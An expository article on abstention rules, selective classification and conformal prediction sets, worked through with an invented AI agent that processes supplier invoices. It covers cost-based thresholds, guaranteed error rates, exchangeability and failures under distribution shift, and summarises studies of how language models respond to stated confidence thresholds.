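# Selective prediction, abstention and conformal guarantees under novel conditions

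## What an abstention rule is and what it can promise

An abstention rule is a procedure for deciding when a predictive model should not answer. Most machine-learning models return a prediction for every input, including inputs on which they are very likely to be wrong. A model with an abstention rule can decline and leave the case to a person or another system. Engineers and statisticians have worked on such rules since the 1950s, mostly for tasks where a wrong answer does far more harm than a late one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and engineering as examples. Conformal prediction, a newer branch of statistics, addresses the same problem by having the model return a list of candidate answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. A list with several entries is a natural signal to abstain.

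### The invoice agent

An invented example can illustrate all of these ideas. A company uses an AI agent to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month. For each invoice, the agent chooses among four actions: pay it, pay part of it, return it to the supplier for correction, or dispute it. The agent can also abstain, which sends the invoice to a human reviewer. The company has 999 past invoices that were not used to train the agent and whose correct actions it knows. It computes thresholds from these labelled cases, which are called calibration data. About 20 of each month's invoices are of a kind nobody planned for.

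Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write such a system as a pair $(f, g)$, called a selective classifier. The predictor $f$ maps an invoice $x$ to an action. The selection function $g$ maps the same invoice to 1 if the agent should take that action and 0 if it should abstain. In practice, $g$ usually comes from a confidence score. The agent's model gives each of the four actions a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and the agent acts only when the highest score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9.

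Two numbers describe how the agent does. Its answer rate is the share of invoices on which it acts, $E[g(X)]$. Its selective risk is the error rate among those invoices alone:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}$$

where $Y$ is the correct action and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. If the agent acts on 9,000 invoices and gets 90 of them wrong, its answer rate is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. Neither number means much without the other, since an agent that acts only on its single easiest invoice can have a selective risk of zero and be useless. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate. It also lowers the selective risk, provided that the confidence score ranks invoices roughly by how likely the agent is to be right about them.

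That proviso matters a lot for the 20 unusual invoices. If the agent acts on all 20 and gets every one wrong, along with 70 ordinary ones, the selective risk is still 1%.

### Familiar but unclear, or simply unfamiliar

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the case is of a familiar kind but the model cannot reliably pick the right answer. Novelty rejection applies when the case is too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be trusted.

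For an ambiguous invoice, take a regular supplier that bills for 100 boxes when the warehouse counted 96. In the past the right action was sometimes to pay for 96 and sometimes to dispute the bill, depending on a phone call that left no trace in the data. The agent's scores might be 0.49 for part payment, 0.44 for dispute, 0.04 for payment and 0.03 for return. The largest is well below 0.9, so the invoice goes to the reviewer, who can pick up the phone. More training data of the same sort would not have helped, because the deciding fact is missing from all of it. (Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.)

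As an example of a novel invoice, suppose one supplier buys another mid-contract and both companies bill for the same delivery. The customer has already paid the old supplier when the new owner's invoice arrives with the right order number, quantity and price. The right action is to dispute it. But the invoice has every feature that marked invoices as payable in the training data, so the score for "pay" could easily be 0.97, and the agent would pay twice. This is a missed novelty, meaning a novel case that the system treats as routine.

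The problem with the score is that its four numbers, which must add up to 1, compare the four actions with one another but don't measure how far the invoice is from the invoices in the training data.

Rejection rules have had this gap from the start. C. K. Chow published the founding paper in 1957 and a sequel in 1970 (both reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). Chow's problem was a machine that reads characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, where worn print can make one numeral resemble another. The machine calculates how probable each character is, given the signal, and rejects the signal if no character's probability reaches a threshold. A rejected character is rescanned or inspected manually. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, provided the designer knows how often each character occurs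 and how the noise behaves. Chow conceded in the 1957 paper that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to get.

An example in the 1970 paper shows what happens far from the data. Two classes are equally common, and their measurements follow bell curves of equal width. The best rule rejects any measurement within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two centres and accepts everything else. If the centres are at −1 and +1, the standard deviation is 1 and the required probability is 0.9, the rejection zone runs from about −1.1 to 1.1. A measurement of 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer centre, so neither class would realistically produce it, but the rule accepts it with a computed probability within a few billionths of 1. This is correct under Chow's assumptions, because if only two classes exist, the measurement almost certainly belongs to the nearer one. It is wrong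 when the input belongs to neither class, such as a coffee stain on a cheque.

Some novel cases produce scattered scores, which a confidence threshold will catch, but the method doesn't guarantee that a novel case will produce them. The usual remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the predictor runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers typically use such filters for novelty only, and that a rejector needs access to the predictor's output to deal with ambiguity. A filter can also compare cases only on recorded features. If the invoice system stores amounts and order numbers but not the supplier's identity, the filter may classify the second bill for the same delivery as routine, just as the agent did. The same survey lists several sources of novelty: situations missing from the training set, inputs built to mislead the model, outliers from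 causes such as broken sensors, and gradual drift. In an accounts department, the corresponding examples would be a merger, a forged bill, a garbled scan and a slow change in how suppliers write their invoices.

### Rejection, deferral and prediction sets

Rejection is the simplest of the three tools. The agent either acts or abstains, and the rule does not depend on how well anyone else would handle the case. The guarantee usually limits selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases where the agent acts. For example, the agent will make mistakes on at most 1% of the invoices it acts on. The designer can instead fix the answer rate and minimize the risk, or assign a penalty to each abstention, as Chow did.

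A deferral rule sends a case to a particular decision-maker and takes that decision-maker's abilities into account. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the human expert in this setting as a second predictor that nobody can retrain and that may be inconsistent. The rule has to compare the agent's chance of being right with the reviewer's. Suppose that on barely legible scans the agent chooses correctly 70% of the time and the reviewer 60%. A rejection rule with a threshold of 0.9 would hand these scans to the reviewer and increase errors, whereas a good deferral rule would leave them with the agent. A deferral rule's promise covers the combined errors and costs of the agent and reviewer. It depends on a record of how the reviewer has done on similar cases, which does not exist for a new kind of invoice.

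With prediction sets, the agent returns a list of actions instead of one. For the 96 boxes, the list might be {pay in part, dispute}. The list is guaranteed to contain the correct action with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the sets grow when the model is uncertain or the case is hard, so their size measures uncertainty. The company can let the agent act when the list has one entry and call the reviewer otherwise. Conformal prediction is the standard way to compute from calibration data how long the lists must be. Its guarantee holds however poor the underlying model is, though a poor model produces lists too long to be useful.

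### Two meanings of "coverage"

The literature uses the word "coverage" for two different quantities. Ruggieri and Pugnana, following the custom in selective prediction, define it as the share of cases the system answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define marginal coverage as the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer:

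$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set and $\alpha$ the error level that the user has chosen. So "90% coverage" might mean that the agent acts on 9,000 of the 10,000 invoices, or that about 9,000 of its lists contain the correct action. The two can even move in opposite directions. If the company raises the required hit rate from 90% to 99%, the lists get longer, fewer of them have a single entry, and the agent acts on fewer invoices. It is safer to call the share of answered cases the answer rate, and to keep "set coverage" for the hit rate of the lists.

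Set coverage also differs from selective risk. Suppose half of the 10,000 lists have several entries and always include the right action, while 1,000 of the 5,000 single-entry lists are wrong. Set coverage is 90%, as promised, but the agent acts only on the single-entry lists, so its selective risk is 20%.

A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, not for each case or each kind of case. At 90% set coverage, the company should expect about 1,000 misses a month, and all 20 of the unplanned invoices can be among them without breaching the guarantee. Shafer and Vovk (2007) add in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that the stated probability applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data. The 90% is therefore not the probability that the list for a particular invoice is correct, since an empty list is certainly wrong and a list of all four actions is certainly right.

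### Shuffled invoices

The conformal guarantee requires one assumption about the data, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Shafer and Vovk give an example in which Joe observes a series of values, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill. If the values are exchangeable, Bill can do no better at reconstructing their order than by drawing tiles at random.

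Suppose we shuffle five cards representing four past invoices and one new one, with amounts of $120, $300, $310, $450 and $9,000. Under exchangeability, each card, including the $9,000 one, has a 1 in 5 chance of being the new invoice. Suppose we then rank 999 calibration invoices and one new invoice by how badly the correct action fits each, according to the model's own measure. Ignoring ties, the new invoice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the worst fit and a 1 in 10 chance of being among the worst 100. The guarantee comes from this counting, so it doesn't require knowing how invoices are distributed. The invoices also need not be independent. Cards drawn one by one from a finite pile are exchangeable, although each draw affects what remains.

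A change of year is enough to break the assumption. If a new tax rate applies from January and the four old cards date from December, anyone can pick out the new card by its tax line, even after the cards are shuffled. The same happens when the company starts renting computing power and receives its first bill for usage charged by the second.

Statisticians sort such changes by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when the company takes on many more foreign suppliers without changing its payment rules. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but the cases with each answer look as they did before. For example, disputes could double in a bad quarter while disputable invoices look the same as always. More general shifts obey neither restriction. A new regulation might mean that the company should return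 an invoice in January that it should have paid in December, even though every field is identical.

Novel cases can also appear without a shift. Suppose the 20 unplanned invoices are 20 separate oddities, each of which has always turned up about once a month and always will. Past and future invoices are then exchangeable, so the guarantee holds. But a random sample of 999 invoices has about a 90% chance of missing any given oddity, so the thresholds will usually be set without any example of it. The guarantee still holds on average, which it may not after a shift, but it offers no protection for that oddity.

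Angelopoulos and Bates credit the coverage theorem to a 1999 paper by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the full theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Chow's designer had to know the statistics of the noise, but a user of conformal prediction has to assume only exchangeability, a much weaker condition under which the next case could equally well have come anywhere in the pile. Even that assumption may not hold for the invoice from the merged supplier. It remains unclear which of these promises, if any, hold for a case that nobody foresaw.

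## Setting a rejection threshold from costs or a target error rate

The invoice agent's threshold of 0.9 was just a round number. The company can derive a better one by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs $500 on average, a review costs $25 and a right action costs nothing. If the agent's best action has probability $p$ of being right, acting has an expected cost of $500(1-p)$ dollars. A review costs $25 whatever $p$ is. Acting is therefore cheaper when

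$$500(1-p) < 25, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.95.$$

At $p = 0.95$ the two options have the same expected cost. In general, the agent should act when $p$ is at least 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. This is Chow's rule in terms of money. The monthly bill is the sum of the costs of the separate invoices, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each invoice gives the lowest expected total.

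Some mistakes cost more than others. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a rule for any table of costs. The agent should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, and abstain if even that action is expected to cost more than a review. Suppose a review costs $25, paying a bill the company should have disputed costs $2,000, and disputing one it should have paid costs $100. If paying and disputing are the only alternatives to review, the agent should pay only when the probability that paying is correct is above 0.9875, but it can dispute when the probability that disputing is correct is above 0.75.

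The review cost has to include the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. If a review costs $25 and an error costs $500, a reviewer who gets 2% of invoices wrong adds $10 to the expected cost of each review, which lowers the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.93. The calculation also assumes that the review cost stays constant as the queue grows, which is doubtful because reviewers have limited attention.

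The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Of all the invoices that the agent scores at 0.96, it should act correctly on 96%. If it is right on only 85%, acting on each of them has an expected cost of $75, three times the price of a review, but the rule computes $20 and lets the agent act. For the duplicate bill after the supplier takeover, the agent gave "pay" too high a score, 0.97, so the rule computes an expected cost of $15 and approves the payment.

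### Fixing an error rate or an answer rate instead

Many organisations can't assign a cost to abstention. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. Franc and colleagues mention applications where errors and rejections are measured in different units, as they would be if the harm from a wrong diagnosis were measured in years of life lost and a second opinion in money.

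Two formulations do not require a rejection cost, and Franc and colleagues credit both to a 2005 paper by Tadeusz Pietraszek. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets the highest acceptable selective risk and looks for the rule with the highest answer rate within that limit. In the bounded-abstention model, the designer sets the lowest acceptable answer rate and looks for the rule with the lowest selective risk that meets it. The second model would suit an accounts department whose reviewers can handle at most 2,000 invoices a month.

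Franc and colleagues proved that both formulations, and Chow's, have the same kind of optimal solution. The designer can keep whichever predictor would be best without abstention. The selection function then accepts a case if its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be accepted at random with a set probability.

It's easiest to see why with made-up numbers. Suppose the month's invoices fall into three groups:

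| Kind of invoice | Number | Chance the agent is wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 |
| Slightly unusual | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| Unclear | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

With costs of $500 and $25, the agent should accept any invoice with less than a 5% chance of error. It therefore accepts the routine and slightly unusual invoices, for an answer rate of 90% and a selective risk of about 1.3%. If the company instead caps selective risk at 1%, the agent can accept all the routine invoices and about 1,167 of the slightly unusual ones, picked at random, for an answer rate of about 82%. If the company requires an answer rate of at least 80%, the agent accepts the routine invoices and 1,000 slightly unusual ones, for a selective risk of about 0.94%.

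In all of these solutions, the agent acts on the safest invoices first, and only the stopping point differs. Any other order would be worse. If the agent acted on an unclear invoice while a reviewer checked a slightly unusual one, swapping the two would reduce the expected errors without changing the answer rate. The coin toss is needed here because 2,000 invoices have exactly the same risk. With finely graded scores, it rarely matters.

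The 1% cap applies to the average error rate, so the agent still acts on some invoices with a 4% chance of error because the routine ones offset them. The cap also implies a price for a review, even if the manager refuses to set one. An agent that stops partway through the 4% group behaves as Chow's rule would if a review cost $20, which is 4% of the $500 cost of an error.

The formulations differ in what they require of the confidence score. The company needs accurate probabilities to apply Chow's rule directly, but it only needs a score that ranks invoices correctly to meet a target error rate or answer rate, because it can find the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases.

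### A guaranteed error rate from 999 past invoices

The error rate measured on a sample may differ from the true rate, especially if the company tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, deals with both problems. It takes a trained predictor, any confidence score, a target for selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

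The company sorts its 999 calibration invoices by confidence and starts with the middle threshold, which lets the agent act on the 500 most confident cases. Suppose the target error rate is 3% and the agent gets 2 of the 500 wrong. An upper bound on the true error rate, computed as described below, is about 1.8%. That is under the target, so the company next tries a looser threshold that accepts 749 cases. If 15 of those are wrong, the bound is about 3.7%, which is too high, so the third threshold falls between the first two and accepts 624. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes ten steps for 999 cases, since $\log_2 999$ rounds up to 10.

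The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in a fixed number of independent cases. Suppose one of the thresholds accepts 600 cases, 6 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. To find out how much higher, the company looks for the rate $b$ at which a sample this lucky would turn up only 5% of the time:

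$$\sum_{j=0}^{6}\binom{600}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{600-j} = 0.05$$

The solution is $b \approx 1.96\%$. At that error rate, 600 cases would contain about 12 errors on average, and the chance of 6 or fewer would be 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. So for a single threshold chosen in advance, the company can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 2.0%.

But the search tries ten thresholds, and each bound has its own chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the ten chances. To keep the total at 5%, the procedure allows each bound only a 0.5% chance of failure. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the equation raises the bound from 2.0% to $b \approx 2.59\%$.

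As with conformal sets, the stated probability applies to the procedure. If we repeated the procedure on many fresh samples of 999 invoices, the true selective risk would exceed the computed bound at most 5% of the time.

Low targets require a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% under the same ten-step correction, the agent would have to act on at least 528 calibration invoices with no errors, or about 740 with one. A bad confidence score doesn't invalidate the bound but can leave it far from the target, so the company should rely on the reported bound, not the target it set.

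Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. Without abstention, the network classified 93.5% of images correctly. With a target error rate of 1% and $\delta = 0.001$, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong, just under the bound of 0.99%. Their confidence score was the largest of the network's class scores, the same kind that the invoice agent uses. They also compared this score with one based on how much the network's output varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, when the network answered 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Either score would have produced a valid guarantee, but with the second the network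 would have answered far fewer images at the same risk.

All of this assumes that the calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Even then, the bound limits only the average error rate, so the agent could get all 20 unplanned invoices wrong and still meet it. If the distribution changes, the bound itself can fail. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1%, and then a merger brings in 300 duplicate bills, all of which the agent pays. Its selective risk for the month is about 5.7%, more than twice the bound. The company could not have foreseen this from the calibration data, and measurements on shifted data show that confidence scores do fail in this way.

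Researchers have also started to use the fixed-error-rate formulation in training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that computes an abstention threshold from a batch of questions for a chosen risk tolerance, then rewards a language model when its stated confidence falls on the correct side of that threshold.

### Telling a language model the threshold

With language models there is a more direct option, which is to put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide. The idea comes from exam marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a mistake. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ with each question. A right answer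 earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

This is Chow's rule again. A right action saves the company $25 compared with sending the invoice to review, and a wrong one loses $475, or 19 times as much. The penalty $t/(1-t)$ is also 19 at $t = 0.95$.

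Models respond weakly to these instructions, and sometimes to the wrong part of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

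Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models tested included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were mostly wrong. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score on that test from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where constant abstention scores 0. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that its decisions did not reflect, but the score stayed negative because that confidence was still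 far too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

Wording may explain part of the disagreement between these studies, since Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining while Wang and colleagues threatened a penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (2026) varied the two separately in a test of GPT-5 mini. When the penalty rose from 1 point to 100, the error rate among answered questions barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 points to 40, the error rate fell to 28.5%. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained on every question when abstaining earned 40.

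The clearest evidence that models can respond to a prompt's wording without applying its threshold comes from Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A company that added such a line to its agent's prompt might see abstentions rise sharply and wrongly conclude that the agent was applying its 95% threshold.

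Larger models seem to use some internal measure of confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the instructed threshold was higher. With no instructed threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%.

Training can make the response stronger. He, He and colleagues (2026) worked out why earlier attempts had failed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The usual algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the algorithm leaves them unchanged.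 With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the algorithm again produces 1 and −1. This cancels out the size of the penalty, which was supposed to teach the model the difference between a low target and a high one.

He and colleagues dropped the division and shrank the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On a test of obscure facts, where the model could correctly answer only about 5% of the questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average.

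The scoring rule can't fix this alone because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, it provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. Enforcing the threshold from outside the model has the same weakness if the data change. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were correct, used labelled questions to convert the replies into probabilities, and applied the threshold to those. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the labels came from the test questions, but did worse than that line at 0.75 when the labels came from one trivia collection and the test questions from another. Both collections consist of short factual questions, so this was a mild change compared with a new kind of invoice.

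### Abstention as a hedge against changed outcomes

So far we have assumed that the company knows the right action for every past invoice. Often it would know only the outcome of the action it took. If it paid a bill, for example, it wouldn't know how a dispute would have ended. In statistics, policy learning means learning a decision rule from such records.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose between two actions or abstain. A policy that abstains receives the expected outcome of a coin toss between the two actions, plus a small extra reward $p$. Choosing the better action beats abstaining when its expected outcome exceeds the other's by more than $2p$. The extra reward also speeds up learning. With $n$ past cases, the guaranteed limit on the policy's shortfall from the best available rule shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.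 Without the extra reward, it would generally shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They also proved that maximising the ordinary outcome with this abstention bonus, set to $p = \alpha/2$, is the same as maximising the worst-case outcome when an opponent can alter the outcomes for each kind of case by a total of at most $\alpha$ after the policy is fixed. (The change is measured by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance by which outcomes have to move.) If the policy always chooses one action, the opponent can apply the whole change to that action, and the loss is $\alpha$. If the policy tosses a coin, each action is used half the time, so the loss is $\alpha/2$. Tossing a coin therefore has a worst-case advantage of $\alpha/2$, which equals the bonus.

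For example, suppose outcomes are rated from 0 to 1 and, for some kind of invoice, paying has averaged 0.80 and disputing 0.72. If outcomes may have shifted by up to 0.10, paying could yield as little as 0.70, while a coin toss between the two would yield at least 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71. With a bonus of 0.05, abstaining scores 0.76 + 0.05 = 0.81 against 0.80 for paying, so it wins by the same margin of 0.01.

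This gives the company a reason to abstain that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence score, and it is the only result here that allows for conditions different from those in the records. But it covers only two actions, and the invoice agent has four. It also requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving either action in the past, and a new kind of invoice has no past cases. Finally, someone has to choose $\alpha$. After the supplier takeover, paying a bill that looks normal goes from nearly the best outcome to nearly the worst, a change of perhaps 0.9. A policy with $\alpha$ set that high would act only where one action beat the other by more than 0.9, so it would abstain in almost every case.

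## Building a prediction set and using it to act or ask

Chow's rule goes wrong when the agent's probabilities are wrong. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, uses the same unreliable scores but compares them with the scores the model gave to the correct actions on past invoices, rather than treating them as probabilities.

### From 999 scores to a list of actions

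The company first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate action fits an invoice. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for the action. If the model gives "pay" 0.97, paying has a nonconformity score of 0.03. The rest takes three steps:

1. For each of the 999 calibration invoices, compute the nonconformity score of the correct action.
2. Sort the 999 numbers and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.62.
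3. For a new invoice, compute the nonconformity score of all four actions and keep every action that scores 0.62 or less.

With this cut-off, an action stays on the list if the model gave it at least 0.38. When the bill was for 100 boxes but the warehouse counted 96, the model gave part payment 0.49 and dispute 0.44, so both stay and the other two drop out. For the duplicate bill after the supplier takeover, the model gave "pay" 0.97, so the list is {pay}, which is wrong.

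In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error level $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 999 cases, $k$ is 900 for 90% set coverage and 990 for 99%. With fewer than nine cases, $k$ for 90% coverage is larger than $n$, so no cut-off exists and the method keeps all four actions.

### Why the list is right 90% of the time

The proof starts by adding the new invoice's score for its correct action to the 999 calibration scores. If the old and new invoices are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.

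Suppose it ranks 900th or lower. Then at most 899 of the old scores are below it, so the 900th smallest old score is above it and the correct action stays on the list. If it ranks 901st or higher, at least 900 old scores are below it and the correct action drops out. Therefore

$$P(Y \in C(X)) = P(\text{rank} \le 900) = \frac{900}{1000} = 0.9.$$

The agent doesn't need to know which action is correct, because it applies the same cut-off to all four. Ties can only raise the coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, or 0.1 percentage points here.

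The proof works even for a useless model. If the model gave each action a random number, each action would have about a 90% chance of staying on the list, and the list would contain about 3.6 of the four actions on average.

It matters that the model never trained on the calibration invoices. If it had, their nonconformity scores would usually be too low and the cut-off too strict, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. An older version, full conformal prediction, avoids setting data aside by retraining the model for every candidate answer with the new case included. This uses the data more efficiently but takes far more computation.

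The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the company has only one. If the invoices are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, the long-run coverage of a cut-off based on 999 cases follows a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, so the company will probably get coverage between 88% and 92%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, it could use roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

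### On average, but not for each invoice

Suppose 9,000 of the month's invoices are domestic and 1,000 are foreign. If the lists contain the correct action for 94% of the domestic invoices and 54% of the foreign ones, overall coverage is 90%. The marginal guarantee holds even though the lists omit the correct action for almost half of the foreign invoices.

The company can fix this by computing a separate cut-off for each group. If 199 of the calibration invoices are foreign, the foreign cut-off is the 180th smallest of their scores, and the same proof works with 200 ranks instead of 1,000. If a group has fewer than nine calibration cases, each of its invoices gets a list of all four actions and goes to the reviewer. This is a sensible default for a new kind of invoice, but the system has to recognise that the invoice belongs to a new group. If the groups are domestic and foreign, the duplicate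 bill is assigned to one of them.

The groups can also depend on the correct action. If "dispute" was the correct action for 39 calibration invoices, the agent can keep it on a list whenever its score is no higher than the 36th smallest score among those 39. "Dispute" will then appear on at least 90% of the lists where it is the right action. But a month with 390 such invoices could still have 39 misses, and those could include all 20 of the unplanned invoices.

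A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage for every possible invoice, down to its exact amount and wording. No method can provide this for every distribution of invoices without producing nearly useless lists. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the result to a 2012 paper by Vovk and a 2014 paper by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

To see why, consider an invoice description that has never occurred and any action, such as "return". Suppose a second world differs from ours only in that one invoice in a billion has this description, and the correct action for it is always "return". A method whose guarantee holds in every world must list "return" for this invoice at least 90% of the time in the second world. But 999 calibration invoices from that world would almost certainly look just like 999 from ours, so the method would produce the same lists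 in both. It must therefore list "return" for this description about 90% of the time in our world too.

The same argument applies to the other three actions. Each of the four has to appear on the list at least 90% of the time, so the list averages at least 3.6 actions, which is no better than the model with random scores. For a numerical prediction, such as the amount owed, the interval would have infinite average length. The result assumes inputs detailed enough that no exact description has a positive probability of recurring.

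If we assume that similar invoices usually have similar correct actions, a method can learn from near neighbours and approach 90% coverage for each invoice as the data grow. The duplicate bill violates that assumption because it looks like thousands of payable invoices, but the company should not pay it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a cruder option: raising overall coverage until it limits the miss rate in even a small group. The 20 unplanned invoices are 0.2% of the month's total. If the lists miss at most 0.02% of all invoices, the miss rate in any group that size is at most 10%, even if every miss falls in it. But 99.98% coverage requires at least 4,999 calibration cases. With 999, every list would contain all four actions. The guarantee would also still depend on such invoices having been as common in the past as they are now.

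### Acting on lists with one entry

If the agent acts only when its list has one entry, its selective risk (the error rate among the cases where it acts) can be well above 10%, even though only 10% of all lists miss the right action.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the correct error rate for problems with two possible answers. A list with both answers is always right and an empty list is always wrong. The remaining misses must all come from lists with one entry, so the error rate among those is

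$$\frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty list})}{P(\text{one entry})}.$$

With 90% set coverage, 60% of lists holding one entry and no empty lists, the agent is wrong on at most 0.10/0.60, or 16.7%, of the cases where it acts. In the invoice example, it would act on 6,000 invoices and get at most 1,000 wrong. It would get fewer wrong if some of the misses occurred on longer lists, since a list of two or three of the four actions can also omit the right one. If 300 of the 1,000 misses occurred on longer lists, the agent would get 700 of the 6,000 wrong, or 11.7%.

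The company can use the formula to estimate the maximum by counting lists, without knowing any correct actions. If it wants an error rate of at most 1% among the invoices on which the agent acts, it could set $\alpha$ to 0.5% and check that at least half the lists still have one entry. The result is an estimate because the true coverage of any particular cut-off varies a little.

A different nonconformity score can also change how often the agent acts. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to produce more single-entry lists at the same coverage. If the share of single-entry lists rose from 60% to 80%, the maximum error rate among them would fall from 16.7% to 12.5%. The agent could still make up to 1,000 mistakes a month, because the guarantee allows the same number of misses.

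Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as part of a wider problem, which is that coverage can be lower among cases selected by some rule. They address it by calibrating only on past cases that the same rule would have selected. Suppose the company wants 90% coverage among invoices whose highest model score is above 0.9, and 599 calibration invoices qualify. Using the 540th smallest of their nonconformity scores as the threshold gives that coverage. Some of the resulting lists may have several entries, so that coverage doesn't directly bound the agent's error rate when it acts alone.

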